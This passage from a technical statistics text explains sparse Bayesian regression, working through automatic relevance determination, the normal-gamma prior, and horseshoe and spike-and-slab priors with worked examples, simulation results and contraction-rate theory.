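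Positive values of a and r guarantee a proper posterior, given a mild condition on the noise. Tipping mentions 0.0001 as a possible choice. But the precisions of unwanted terms then typically become large and stay finite, so their coefficients are small instead of zero and the analyst needs a threshold to remove them. Dixit and Roy (2021), in *Analyzing Relevance Vector Machines using a single penalty approach*, instead replace the separate precisions with a single one, which allows several improper priors. This does not shorten the model, because a shared variance removes no terms.

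### ARD as a repeated lasso

Wipf and Nagarajan found a way to maximise the marginal likelihood by solving a series of lasso problems, which makes it easier to compare the two methods. The log-determinant part of the objective is a concave function of the variances, so a flat surface that touches it at the current variances lies above it everywhere else. If the analyst replaces the log-determinant with this surface, what remains is a convex problem, which has no false optima. Eliminating the variances from it leaves a lasso in which each coefficient has its own penalty:

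minimise (sum of squared errors) + 2σ² × (sum of √zᵢ × |βᵢ|)

Here zᵢ is the slope of the log-determinant with respect to the variance of term i. After each lasso fit, the algorithm sets vᵢ to |βᵢ|/√zᵢ, computes new slopes and fits again. Researchers call this a reweighted L1 method, where L1 means a penalty on absolute values.

For a single coefficient with s = 1, the slope is 1/(v + 1), and each lasso fit moves the estimate towards zero by √z. The algorithm starts with z = 1, so the first fit is an ordinary lasso. An estimate of 5 becomes 4, which implies a variance of 4 and a penalty of 0.45 for the next fit. The next three fits give 4.55, 4.70 and 4.76, converging to the 4.8 in the earlier table. An estimate of 0.8 goes to zero in the first fit and its penalty stays at 1, so it stays at zero. The first fit applies the one-standard-error cut-off, and the later ones undo most of the lasso's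 shrinkage of large effects.

Each fit uses standard software. Wipf and Nagarajan prove that the series converges to a local optimum or, rarely, to a saddle point, where the objective is flat but not optimal. They also show that ARD is equivalent to least squares with a single fixed penalty on the coefficients. This penalty depends on the noise level and the whole set of candidates, so it generally does not split into a separate penalty for each coefficient. It behaves almost like a count of the active terms when the noise is low and is closer to the lasso's penalty when the noise is high.

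If the candidates are uncorrelated and scaled to equal length, the ARD objective has one optimum, while a penalty on the number of active terms gives 2^M local optima for M candidates, or about a million for 20. In this case the ARD estimate is b − s²/b, already known in statistics as the non-negative garrote.

ARD can also have many local optima when there are more candidates than observations. Wipf and Nagarajan compare it, in the limit of no noise, with penalties that treat each coefficient separately and always have the sparsest solution as their best one. By their formula, such penalties have between 92,379 and 184,756 local optima for 20 candidates and 10 observations. ARD has at most 184,756 and usually far fewer, and no separate penalty can guarantee a smaller number. In a simulation with 11 candidates and 10 observations, the separate penalty had several local optima along the line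 of possible solutions. ARD smoothed them out and kept the sparsest solution as its best.

Even with fewer local optima, the fit may not find the best one. Cai warns that two people who fit the same model to the same data can end up with different active terms because they started from different values. Cai advises running the fit from several starting points, keeping the result with the highest marginal likelihood, and treating the selection with caution if the results vary widely. Anyone who explains a model by its active terms should report this check, because readers cannot tell from the final list whether another start would have produced a different one.

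### One lengthscale per input

The Gaussian-process version of ARD uses the same objective. The matrix C becomes the noise variance on the diagonal plus the function's overall variance times a matrix of prior correlations between its values. Each input's lengthscale controls how quickly those correlations fall as that input changes. Shorter lengthscales make the function more flexible, which improves the fit part of the objective and worsens the log-determinant part.

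A short lengthscale on an irrelevant input incurs the penalty without improving the fit, so the marginal likelihood rises as that lengthscale grows. In Cai's two-input simulation, the irrelevant input's lengthscale therefore grew to about 140, while the relevant input's settled at 1.7, where the gain in fit balanced the penalty. If the analyst chose the function and the lengthscales together to give the closest fit, without averaging over functions, there would be no penalty, and the lengthscales would shrink towards zero until the model reproduced the noise.

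The lengthscale of 140 is large but finite. Each pair of data points contributes a term proportional to d²/ℓ³ to the gradient for a lengthscale ℓ, where d is their distance in that input. For the same d, this term is more than half a million times smaller at 140 than at 1.7, so the optimiser practically stops before it removes the input completely. Cai calls the result effective sparsity, as opposed to the exact zeros of the linear model, and the analyst still has to choose the lengthscale above which an input counts as removed.

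### From MacKay's networks to unreliable data points

ARD was used in neural networks before it was applied to Gaussian processes. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay had used the evidence to compare models and to choose regularising constants, which set the prior variances. He and Radford Neal then developed ARD for networks with many possible inputs. Neal sampled the variances with Monte Carlo simulation instead of maximising over them. He also showed that a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer grows, which gave researchers a reason to apply ARD to Gaussian processes.

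MacKay's *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes the winning entry in the 1993 energy contest. The task was to predict a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water over 54 days from temperature, humidity, sunlight and wind. MacKay included moving averages of the weather over several periods and used ARD to determine which were relevant, fitting 28 regularising constants in each network. For heating water, the time of year and the current temperature mattered most. Average humidity over the previous 72 hours was relevant, but current humidity was not. An engineer could check these findings against what is known about how buildings store heat and moisture.

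To measure what ARD contributed, MacKay continued training the final networks with only three regularising constants, and their error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data the effect was smaller and mixed. The standard error measure was 10.3 with ARD and 11.4 without it for electricity, 13.0 and 13.5 for cooling water, and 15.2 and 14.2 for heating water, where ARD did slightly worse. MacKay thought ARD's greatest benefit may have been guidance on which inputs to include. He also warned that maximising over many hyperparameters can give results unrepresentative of the whole distribution, although he expected the relevances of different inputs to be nearly independent in this application.

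MacKay removed data points with large errors by hand, because the method assumed equally noisy observations. Some of the oddities turned out to come from cold-water pipes that had burst in a frost. Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood*, automate this step by giving each data point its own noise variance and choosing all of these, together with the prior variances, by maximising the marginal likelihood. The update for a data point is

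new noise variance = (residual)² + (uncertainty of the fitted value at that point)

A point with a residual of 4 and a fit uncertainty of 0.1 gets a noise variance of 16.1, while a point with a residual of 0.5 and the same uncertainty gets 0.35. The first point therefore has 1/46 as much weight in the next fit. EM, MacKay's approach and a related reweighting method all lead to the same rule, and each cycle takes about as much computation as before.

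Timans and colleagues tested joint ARD on real regression tasks after turning 10% of the training outcomes into outliers. The table compares it on three datasets with ordinary ARD and Huber regression, a standard robust method that limits the influence of large residuals but keeps every feature. The share of features in use is an average-like measure that needs no cut-off.

| Dataset | Error, joint ARD with EM | Reduction from ordinary ARD | Error, Huber regression | Features in use, EM | Features in use, MacKay's updates |
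|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.89 | 32% | 2.14 | 29% | 7% |
| Carbon | 0.015 | 70% | 0.015 | 15% | 3% |
| Protein | 526 | 45% | 654 | 12% | 5% |

Joint ARD was at least as accurate as Huber regression and used far fewer features. By the same measure, it kept 91% to 92% of the data points in use with EM, close to the 90% that were clean. The last two columns matter more for explanation. EM and MacKay's updates maximise the same objective and had nearly the same errors, but EM kept about four to six times as many features in use on two datasets and more than twice as many on the third. EM's slow removal of unwanted terms could explain this gap, but so could different local optima. In either case, the list of features in use depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

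Optimising the marginal likelihood directly with gradient steps was less reliable. On the energy data it kept only 64% of the data points in use, so it discounted many clean ones. The method can also miss outliers with unusual inputs, because such a point pulls the fitted curve towards itself and keeps its residual small. The added uncertainty only partly corrects for this. The tests did not cover this case, since their outliers had corrupted outcomes but ordinary inputs. Timans and colleagues also caution against treating a point with low weight as an error without knowing the context. In MacKay's building, a burst pipe was a real event that an engineer might have wanted the model to flag.

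## How the normal-gamma prior shrinks terms

With the normal-gamma prior, the analyst averages over the plausible values of each prior variance, whereas ARD fixes each variance at its best value. Averaging avoids the false certainty that the terms ARD removes are zero, but it leaves no coefficient exactly zero.

### A gamma distribution for each variance

Griffin and Brown give the prior variance v of each coefficient β a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate 1/(2γ²). The shape λ controls how unequal the variances are. Changing the scale γ, which has the same units as β, scales all the variances by the same factor.

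The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so the average v, and therefore the prior variance of β overall, is 2λγ². The excess kurtosis, which measures how much heavier the tails are than those of a normal distribution, is 3/λ. It is zero for a normal distribution and 30 for λ = 0.1. Averaging the normal curves over v gives the density

p(β) = |β|^(λ − ½) K(|β|/γ) / (√π × 2^(λ − ½) × γ^(λ + ½) × Γ(λ))

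where Γ is the gamma function and K is the modified Bessel function of order λ − ½. The formula is hard to read, so the table compares three priors that all have a variance of 2.

| Prior | Probability that β is within 0.1 of zero | Probability that β is beyond 5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6% | 0.04% |
| Normal-gamma, λ = 1, γ = 1 | 10% | 0.7% |
| Normal-gamma, λ = 0.1, γ = 3.16 | 57% | 1.8% |

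Lowering λ while holding the variance fixed moves probability from moderate coefficient sizes to very small and very large ones. An analyst who chooses λ = 0.1 expects most coefficients to be tiny and a few to be large.

When λ is ½ or less, the density rises to infinity at zero, but the probability under the peak is still finite. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 3.16, about 23% of the probability lies within 0.001 of zero and none lies at exactly zero. The infinite peak may matter less than it seems to. *Singularities in Bayesian Inference* (2025) finds that the horseshoe prior, which also has an infinite peak, performs about as well in simulations as a similar prior with a finite one.

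At λ = 1 the formula simplifies to e^(−|β|/γ)/(2γ), the density of the Laplace (double-exponential) distribution. Park and Casella (2008) use this prior in *The Bayesian Lasso*. With this prior, the most probable coefficients given the data are the lasso's estimates. Some of these are exactly zero, but the posterior means are not. With γ = 2 and a standard error of 1, the lasso sets an estimate of 0.4 to zero, while the posterior mean is 0.27.

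*Alternative prior distributions for variable selection* (Griffin and Brown, 2005) shows that the normal-gamma density approaches 1/|β| as λ goes to zero and γ to infinity. This is the same improper prior that Tipping's flat hyperprior produces for ARD.

### What λ implies about the number of terms

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of 1. A term with prior variance v then contributes v to the variance of the outcome, and its share is v divided by the sum of all the terms' variances. Griffin and Brown point out that these shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one, with every parameter equal to λ. The shares do not depend on γ because it multiplies every variance by the same factor.

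The shares can be turned into an effective number of terms. If k terms have a share of 1/k each and the rest have none, the squared shares add up to k × 1/k² = 1/k, so one divided by that sum gives back k. For a Dirichlet distribution over p terms, the expected square of one share is (λ + 1)/(p(pλ + 1)). Multiplying by p and inverting gives

effective number of terms = (pλ + 1)/(λ + 1)

| λ | Calculation for p = 100 | Effective number of terms |
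|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101/2 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 11/1.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2/1.01 | 2.0 |

Using the Bayesian lasso for 100 terms therefore means assuming that the variance is spread over about 50 of them, whatever the value of γ, and that the largest term accounts for only about 5% of the total on average. If only five effects are real, a γ small enough to shrink the other 95 terms also shrinks those five. Griffin and Brown wanted a second parameter to avoid this conflict.

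### How far an estimate moves

The first section gave Griffin and Brown's formula for the shrinkage factor when the standard error is 1. For a standard error of s, the posterior mean is

b + s² × (slope of the log marginal likelihood at b)

The slope is negative for a positive estimate, so the posterior mean is closer to zero than the estimate. If the terms are correlated, the same formula holds in matrix form, and the shift in one coefficient depends on the estimates of the others.

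The normal-gamma density falls roughly like e^(−|β|/γ) far from zero, so the log marginal likelihood there is almost a straight line with slope −1/γ, and the shift approaches s²/γ. With s = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 2, an estimate of 5 becomes 4.5 and an estimate of 10 becomes 9.5. ARD shifts a surviving estimate by s²/b, which gets smaller as the estimate grows. Both normal-gamma priors in the next table have a variance of 8.

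| Estimate b (s = 1) | ARD | Normal-gamma, λ = 1, γ = 2 | Normal-gamma, λ = 0.1, γ = 6.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |

The normal-gamma prior with λ = 0.1 separates small estimates from large ones better than the Laplace prior, because it shrinks the small ones more and the large ones less. When there are 100 candidates, noise alone often produces an estimate of 2. This prior shrinks that estimate by more than half, while ARD shrinks it by only a quarter.

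Griffin and Brown write that when a prior's tails are heavier than normal, the posterior mean tends to the least-squares estimate as the estimate grows. This is true in relative terms, because the fraction of the estimate removed by shrinkage falls towards zero. But the normal-gamma prior has exponential tails, so the amount removed levels off above zero, at about 0.16 when λ = 0.1 and γ = 6.32. A shift this small is harmless for most explanations, but with a small γ the shrinkage could noticeably understate every large effect in the model.

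Griffin and Brown compared the normal-gamma prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which can remove terms outright because it gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero and a normal distribution otherwise. They considered 100 terms, of which the analyst expects five to be non-zero. They gave both priors the same variance and chose λ so that the five largest shares had a median total of 90%, which takes a λ of a few hundredths. The two priors' shrinkage factors were very similar over most of the range, and both dropped sharply from heavy to light shrinkage.

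The spike-and-slab prior shrank the smallest estimates more than the normal-gamma prior did. For large estimates, its shrinkage levels off at a fixed fraction of the estimate, as in ridge regression. For example, if the normal part has a variance of 9, it reduces every large estimate by about a tenth, so 40 becomes 36. A normal-gamma prior with λ = 1 and γ = 2 would reduce 40 to 39.5.

### Small coefficients that never reach zero

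The normal-gamma prior does not shrink any coefficient to exactly zero. Each coefficient has a continuous posterior, which gives zero probability to any single value, and the posterior mean is zero only if the estimate before shrinkage is zero. Aguilar and Bürkner (2025), in *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression*, note that this holds for continuous shrinkage priors in general, and that analysts who need exact zeros can select terms in a separate step after fitting.

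The small coefficients that remain after shrinkage can add up to a large effect. In the earlier example of 100 uncorrelated terms, 95 of which have no effect, the prior with λ = 0.1 and γ = 6.32 shrinks most of the 95 empty terms to coefficients around 0.1, but a few with unlucky estimates keep values near 1. If every input has a standard deviation of 1, the 95 together move the prediction with a standard deviation of about 3.5, almost as much as one real term with a coefficient of 4. An analyst who shows a reader only the five large terms is therefore explaining a different model from the one that makes the predictions. A smaller λ would reduce the combined effect of the empty terms.

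The normal-gamma prior retains more of the uncertainty left by the data than ARD does. For an estimate of 0.8, ARD would remove the term, but the normal-gamma posterior has a peak near zero and a tail that still includes 2, so the analyst can report that the effect is probably small but possibly not.

### Choosing λ and γ

Griffin and Brown note that an analyst can estimate the single hyperparameter in Park and Casella's prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, as in ARD. They found this very difficult for the normal-gamma prior, because the posterior distribution of λ and γ can have many separate peaks, of which an optimiser finds only one.

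Maximising over the coefficients fails for a different reason. When λ is below ½, the prior's infinite peak at zero makes the posterior density infinite there too. Griffin and Brown showed in 2005 that the most probable value of the coefficient is then zero whatever the data, even if the estimate is 500 standard errors from zero. At the time they favoured a related prior with a finite peak and flatter tails. Their 2010 paper instead uses the posterior mean, which depends on the whole distribution, not just its peak.

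They therefore give λ and γ priors of their own:

- λ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the prior is centred on the Bayesian lasso.
- The variance 2λγ² has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean M, where M is the average squared least-squares estimate. If there are too many terms for ordinary least squares, the analyst takes the shortest vector of coefficients that fits the data exactly and divides its sum of squares by the number of observations.

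These defaults hardly favour sparsity. The exponential prior gives only a 10% chance that λ is below 0.1, so evidence for a sparse model has to come from the data. M is calculated from the same data that the analyst will fit, and it includes noise. In the example with five real effects of 4 among 100 terms, M would be about 1.8, although the mean square of the true coefficients is 0.8. This should do little harm, since an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 2 has infinite variance and the data can easily move the estimate away from M.

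### Drawing from the posterior

There is no formula for the posterior once λ and γ are unknown. Griffin and Brown simulate it with a Gibbs sampler, which draws each group of unknowns in turn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After enough cycles, the draws behave like a sample from the joint posterior. One cycle has five steps:

1. Draw the intercept and all the coefficients together from a normal distribution. Given the prior variances, this is the posterior of a ridge regression with a separate penalty for each term.
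2. Draw the noise precision from a gamma distribution with shape n/2, where n is the number of observations, and rate equal to half the sum of squared residuals.
3. Draw each prior variance v from a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution, whose density is proportional to v^(λ − 3/2) × exp(−v/(2γ²) − β²/(2v)). A coefficient near zero makes a small v likely, and a small v keeps the coefficient near zero in the next cycle.
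4. Propose a new λ by multiplying the old one by a random factor, and accept or reject it according to how well it explains the current variances. Griffin and Brown set the size of the factor so that the sampler accepts 20% to 30% of proposals.
5. Draw 1/γ² from a gamma distribution with shape 2 + pλ and rate M/(2λ) plus half the sum of the variances.

Step 4 needs the accept-or-reject rule because the shape of a gamma distribution has no conjugate prior, which would give λ a standard distribution to draw from. *Data Augementation with Polya Inverse Gamma* (2019) describes this as a long-standing problem and proposes a sampler without the rule. Anyone who programs step 4 should derive the acceptance probability themselves, because the formula printed in Griffin and Brown's paper omits the correction for proposing on a logarithmic scale and the dependence of γ's prior on λ. With 100 terms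 the effect of these omissions is probably small, since most of the information about λ comes from the variances.

Step 3 can be awkward when λ and the coefficients are very small, which is common in sparse problems. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016) uses a newer random-number generator that Hörmann and Leydold designed for such cases. Step 1 normally requires inverting a matrix with one row per term. When terms outnumber observations, Griffin and Brown rearrange the calculation so that the matrix has only one row per observation.

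They ran 40,000 cycles for each example and discarded the first 5,000, which left 35,000 versions of the model. Analysts usually report the average coefficients with intervals, but the predictions average over thousands of sets of coefficients.

### Simulations and a test on meat

In their first simulation, Griffin and Brown drew 100 coefficients from a normal-gamma prior with a known λ and generated 50 or 200 observations with independent, normally distributed inputs. They compared the Laplace prior with a normal-gamma prior whose λ was treated as unknown. They measured error as the root mean squared difference between the posterior means and the true coefficients.

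| True λ | Observations | Estimated λ | Error, normal-gamma | Error, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.069 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.203 | 0.452 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.02 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.683 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.87 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.09 | 0.739 | 0.740 |

Compared with using the Laplace prior, estimating λ barely increases the error when that prior is correct, and more than halves it when the true coefficients are sparse and data are scarce. Estimates of λ are poor when its true value is 3, but the error hardly depends on λ at that level. The test favours the normal-gamma prior because the coefficients were drawn from it.

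The second simulation is harder for the normal-gamma prior, because most of the true coefficients are exactly zero and the prior gives exact zeros no probability. There were 50 observations and 100 or 200 candidate terms, of which ten had nonzero coefficients, either all equal to 1 or all equal to 5. The normal-gamma estimates were closer to the truth than the Laplace ones. When the ten coefficients were 5, the normal-gamma prior picked out all of them and shrank them very little.

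With ten real effects of size 5 among 100 candidates, the estimated λ was 0.030, which corresponds to about four effective terms by the formula above. A very small λ means that the variances are extremely unequal, and the near-zero variances of the 90 empty terms also push the estimate down. Reading an estimate of λ as a count of the real effects is therefore risky. With weak effects of size 1 among 200 candidates, the estimate was 0.34 with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.56, so the data could not establish how sparse the model was.

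The real example uses 215 samples of meat. A food analyser measured how strongly each sample absorbed near-infrared light in 100 wavelength channels, and the task was to predict the fat content. Griffin and Brown fitted the model to 172 samples, and again to a random subset of 60, and tested both versions on the remaining 43.

| Samples used for fitting | Prediction error, normal-gamma | Prediction error, Laplace | Median λ |
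|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 1.94 | 3.54 | 0.020 |
| 60 | 2.59 | 3.09 | 0.019 |

Under the normal-gamma prior, only a few channels had coefficients far from zero, and these coefficients were similar whether the model was fitted to 60 samples or 172. Under the Laplace prior, the coefficients for these channels were much smaller with 60 samples than with 172. The stability of the normal-gamma fits counts in favour of using that prior for explanation, since either fit would have given a reader much the same account. Oddly, the Laplace prior predicted worse with more data. A single test set of 43 samples can't show why, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

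Griffin and Brown do not say which wavelengths kept large coefficients or whether fat is known to absorb light there. Neighbouring channels also tend to carry nearly the same information, so a few large coefficients may represent broad regions of the spectrum. A chemist would want to check both points before treating the selected channels as an explanation.

### Recent comparisons

Economists often use this prior in vector autoregressions, which predict each of several series from the past values of all of them and so have many coefficients. Gruber and Kastner (2025), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compared it with several alternatives on simulated data for 20 series. In their sparse design, 10% of the coefficients that link different series were non-zero. In the dense design 80% were, though most were tiny. The table gives errors in the coefficients for 200 time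 points. The Minnesota prior is a normal prior designed for such models, here with its strength estimated from the data.

| Prior | Error, sparse design | Error, dense design |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-gamma, one overall scale | 2.24 | 2.72 |
| Normal-gamma, separate scale and λ for each group | 2.18 | 2.57 |
| Horseshoe, one overall scale | 2.24 | 2.63 |
| Horseshoe, separate scale for each group | 1.76 | 2.10 |
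| Minnesota | 4.13 | 2.00 |

With one overall scale, the normal-gamma and horseshoe priors did about equally well. Both had roughly half the error of the Minnesota prior when the true coefficients were sparse, but the Minnesota prior did better when they were dense. Dividing the coefficients into groups, to separate the effect of a series' own past from the effects of other series, helped the horseshoe much more than the normal-gamma prior.

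On 21 real series for the US economy, the grouped versions of both priors forecast better than the Minnesota prior overall, and the grouped horseshoe scored highest. Gruber and Kastner found that no prior was best throughout the period. The sparse priors gained most of their advantage after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

Their check on sparsity matters more for explanation. They drew sets of 1,000 coefficients from each prior and scored each set from 0, when all coefficients are equally large, to 1, when only one differs from zero. The normal-gamma prior averaged 0.37 with λ = 0.5 and 0.98 with λ = 0.0005, while a normal prior scored 0.21. After they fitted the real data, the priors ranked in a similar order of sparsity. A model may therefore look simple partly because the analyst assumed it would be. Anyone who explains it by its few large terms should also report how λ was chosen and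 how the results change with λ.

Nishina, Onizuka and Hashimoto (2026), in *Global-local shrinkage priors for modeling random effects*, tested the prior on estimates for small areas such as counties, where each area may deviate from an overall trend and most deviations may be negligible. They simulated five patterns of deviations for 100 to 500 areas, with two outcomes per area:

- When the deviations were normally distributed with no sparsity, the normal-gamma model came second to the model that had generated the data.
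- When half the deviations were centred on 5 and the rest on zero, it matched the horseshoe model. When only a fifth were centred on 5, it was slightly worse.
- When the smallest 50% or 80% of the deviations were set to exactly zero, it did clearly worse than the horseshoe model, and its uncertainty intervals were worse too.

Nishina and colleagues attribute the last result to the normal-gamma prior shrinking terms only part of the way to zero, which makes it a poor fit when some terms are exactly zero. Readers of a sparse model usually expect exact zeros, with the other terms clearly present. Nishina and colleagues suggest fitting both priors and using a formal criterion to choose between them.

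## Choosing between priors and fitting methods

The main alternatives to ARD and the normal-gamma prior are the spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors. In their basic forms, all four give each coefficient a normal distribution with its own prior variance v, and they differ in how v is set.

### Four rules for the prior variance

ARD sets v to its best single value, and the normal-gamma prior draws it from a gamma distribution. With the spike-and-slab prior, v has only two possible values. It is zero (the spike) with probability 1 − w and a larger value c² (the slab) with probability w. The data then update w to an inclusion probability for each term:

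odds of inclusion = w/(1 − w) × (marginal likelihood at v = c²)/(marginal likelihood at v = 0)

Suppose w = 0.05 and c² = 9. For an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1, the ratio of marginal likelihoods is 18, and the inclusion probability is 49%.

Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010), in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, draw the square root of v from a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. All the coefficients share the spread of this distribution, the global scale τ. When τ equals the standard error, the shrinkage factor has a U-shaped distribution, with a third of its probability below ¼ and a third above ¾. The prior is named after this shape, which means that most terms are either nearly untouched or nearly removed.

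The horseshoe is also a normal-gamma prior with shape ½ and one extra layer of randomness. In the normal-gamma prior, all the variances share one rate, r = 1/(2γ²). In the horseshoe, each coefficient has its own rate:

v ~ gamma(shape ½, rate r), with r ~ gamma(shape ½, rate τ²)

Averaging over r gives v the density

p(v) = τ / (π√v (v + τ²))

which is the horseshoe's variance density. Near zero it behaves like a gamma density with shape ½, but for large v it falls off as a power of v instead of exponentially. With τ = 1, about 6% of the variances exceed 100. With a normal-gamma prior of shape ½ and γ = 1, practically none do. A coefficient with a large effect can therefore have a large variance without loosening the prior on the others.

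The next table shows the posterior means. The horseshoe and spike-and-slab settings are both based on a guess that 5 of 100 terms are real. The normal-gamma settings come from the previous section and correspond to about ten effective terms, which partly explains why this prior shrinks an estimate of 2 less.

| Estimate (s = 1) | ARD | Normal-gamma, λ = 0.1, γ = 6.32 | Horseshoe, τ = 0.053 | Spike-and-slab, w = 0.05, c² = 9 |
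|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.64 | 4.52 | 4.50 |
| 40 | 39.98 | 39.82 | 39.95 | 36 |

The horseshoe and the spike-and-slab prior with a normal slab give nearly the same results for estimates up to 5. At an estimate of 40, the horseshoe barely shifts the estimate, while the normal slab still shifts it noticeably.

| | ARD | Normal-gamma | Horseshoe | Spike-and-slab |
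|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour at zero | Weak terms get a variance of zero | Infinite peak if λ ≤ ½ | Infinite peak | Positive probability of exactly zero |
| Large effects | Shift fades to nothing | Small constant shift remains | Shift fades to nothing | Normal slab removes a fixed fraction |
| Exact zeros | Yes | No | No | Yes, in individual posterior draws |
| Inclusion probabilities | No | No | No | Yes |
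| Cost | Low | Moderate | Moderate, but sampling can be unstable | High with many terms |

The spike-and-slab prior requires a lot of computation because each combination of active terms is a separate model, and 100 candidates allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Samplers visit only the plausible ones. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2014) reports that some software could then handle hundreds or thousands of candidates, far fewer than the lasso could.

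Leaving large effects almost unshrunk can also cause problems. If one input perfectly separates the two classes in a classification problem, the fit keeps improving as its coefficient grows, and the horseshoe does not limit that growth. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, therefore replace the prior variance v with c²v/(c² + v). With c = 3, a variance of 0.01 hardly changes, while a variance of 1,000 becomes 8.9. This regularised horseshoe shrinks small effects as the original does and large ones as a normal slab would.

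### How fast the posterior closes in on a sparse truth

Suppose we have one estimate, with a standard error of 1, for each of m candidate terms, and only k of the terms have real effects. If k is a small fraction of m, even the best method has a worst-case expected total squared error of about 2k log(m/k). With k = 5, this is 30 for 100 candidates and 76 for 10,000, compared with 100 and 10,000 for least squares. The logarithm reflects the difficulty of identifying which terms have real effects.

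The posterior contraction rate is how fast the posterior concentrates around the true coefficients as m grows. The rate is the best possible if almost all the posterior probability lies within a squared distance of the truth proportional to the minimum achievable error. This is stricter than requiring an accurate posterior mean, because the posterior spread must also be small. Contraction results hold in the limit and ignore constant factors, so they are more useful for identifying poor priors than for justifying an analysis of one dataset.

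Castillo and colleagues prove that a suitable spike-and-slab prior reaches the best rate, up to a small change in the logarithm, in both regression and this simple setting. They use a Laplace slab, and the prior probability of a model has to fall quickly as its number of active terms grows. *Bayesian shrinkage* (Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier proof that a standard normal slab can miss the rate when effects are large, which fits the last row of the first table.

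Castillo and colleagues also show that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the posterior does not add unnecessary terms to the true model. It concentrates on the true model if every real effect is large enough to detect, a condition that any method needs. With 100 candidates, noise alone can produce an estimate of about 3, so real effects of 1 or 2 are easy to miss. The proofs also require that the active terms are not too strongly correlated with each other or with the other candidates. Good prediction is possible without that condition, so an analyst with near-duplicate candidates may have an accurate model and still not know which duplicate belongs in the explanation.

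For the horseshoe prior with known k, van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2014) prove in *The Horseshoe Estimator* that setting τ to k/m gives a worst-case error at most about twice the minimum. In *Adaptive posterior contraction rates for the horseshoe*, van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart (2017) show that the analyst does not need to know k. The analyst can estimate τ by maximising the marginal likelihood or give it a prior, and under mild conditions both methods reach nearly the best contraction rate.

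Van der Pas, Salomond and Schmidt-Hieber (2015) show in *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* that the normal-gamma prior reaches the best contraction rate if the gamma distribution's rate parameter is fixed and its shape λ is within a logarithmic factor of k/m, the fraction of terms that are real. For 5 real terms in 100, λ should be roughly 0.05 to 0.09. The prior's exponential tails are heavy enough because a constant shift of 0.16 adds only about 0.03 to the squared error of each real term. The theorem does not cover Griffin and Brown's default, which puts priors on λ and γ.

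**Bayesian lasso.** The Bayesian lasso has a single scale, so it cannot shrink the empty terms strongly and leave the real ones nearly unchanged. Castillo and colleagues prove that its posterior contracts far too slowly, even though the posterior mode, which is the lasso estimate, is nearly optimal. At the lasso's usual setting, an empty term whose estimate is exactly zero has a posterior variance of about 0.15 with 100 candidates and 0.09 with 10,000. Summed over all the terms, the variance is 15 with 100 candidates, which does no obvious harm, but about 870 with 10,000, where the minimum error is 76. Intervals from this posterior are therefore a poor guide to which effects are zero.

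For uncorrelated terms with known noise, the ARD estimate b − 1/b has an expected squared error of one third for each empty term. The total is about 32 for 95 empty terms and 3,300 for 10,000, so ARD does not reach the best rate either. The likely reason is that ARD has no scale shared across terms, a problem Carvalho and colleagues warn about. Even if 9,000 other terms look empty, the cut-off for the next one stays at one standard error.

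Bhattacharya and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with 100 coefficients, of which 5 or 20 were equal to 7 and the rest were zero. The table gives the average total squared error.

| Method | 5 real effects | 20 real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian lasso | 33.1 | 68.4 |
| Lasso | 21.3 | 69.0 |
| Spike-and-slab with Laplace slab | 12.2 | 51.4 |
| Horseshoe | 8.3 | 37.3 |

The horseshoe probably did better than the spike-and-slab prior because the chosen slab pulls each large estimate about 1 towards zero, which adds about 1 to the error for each real effect. A wider slab might have closed most of the gap. In a separate simulation, van der Pas and colleagues found that the error of the normal-gamma and horseshoe priors grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of terms, while the Laplace prior's error grew at an increasing rate.

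### What each way of fitting loses

**Maximising the marginal likelihood** is fast but treats the chosen hyperparameters as known. For an estimate of 1.5, ARD sets the prior variance to 1.25. The marginal likelihood at a variance of 0 is 80% of its value at 1.25, and at a variance of 10 it is 67%, so the data hardly distinguish between these variances. ARD's posterior does not account for this uncertainty.

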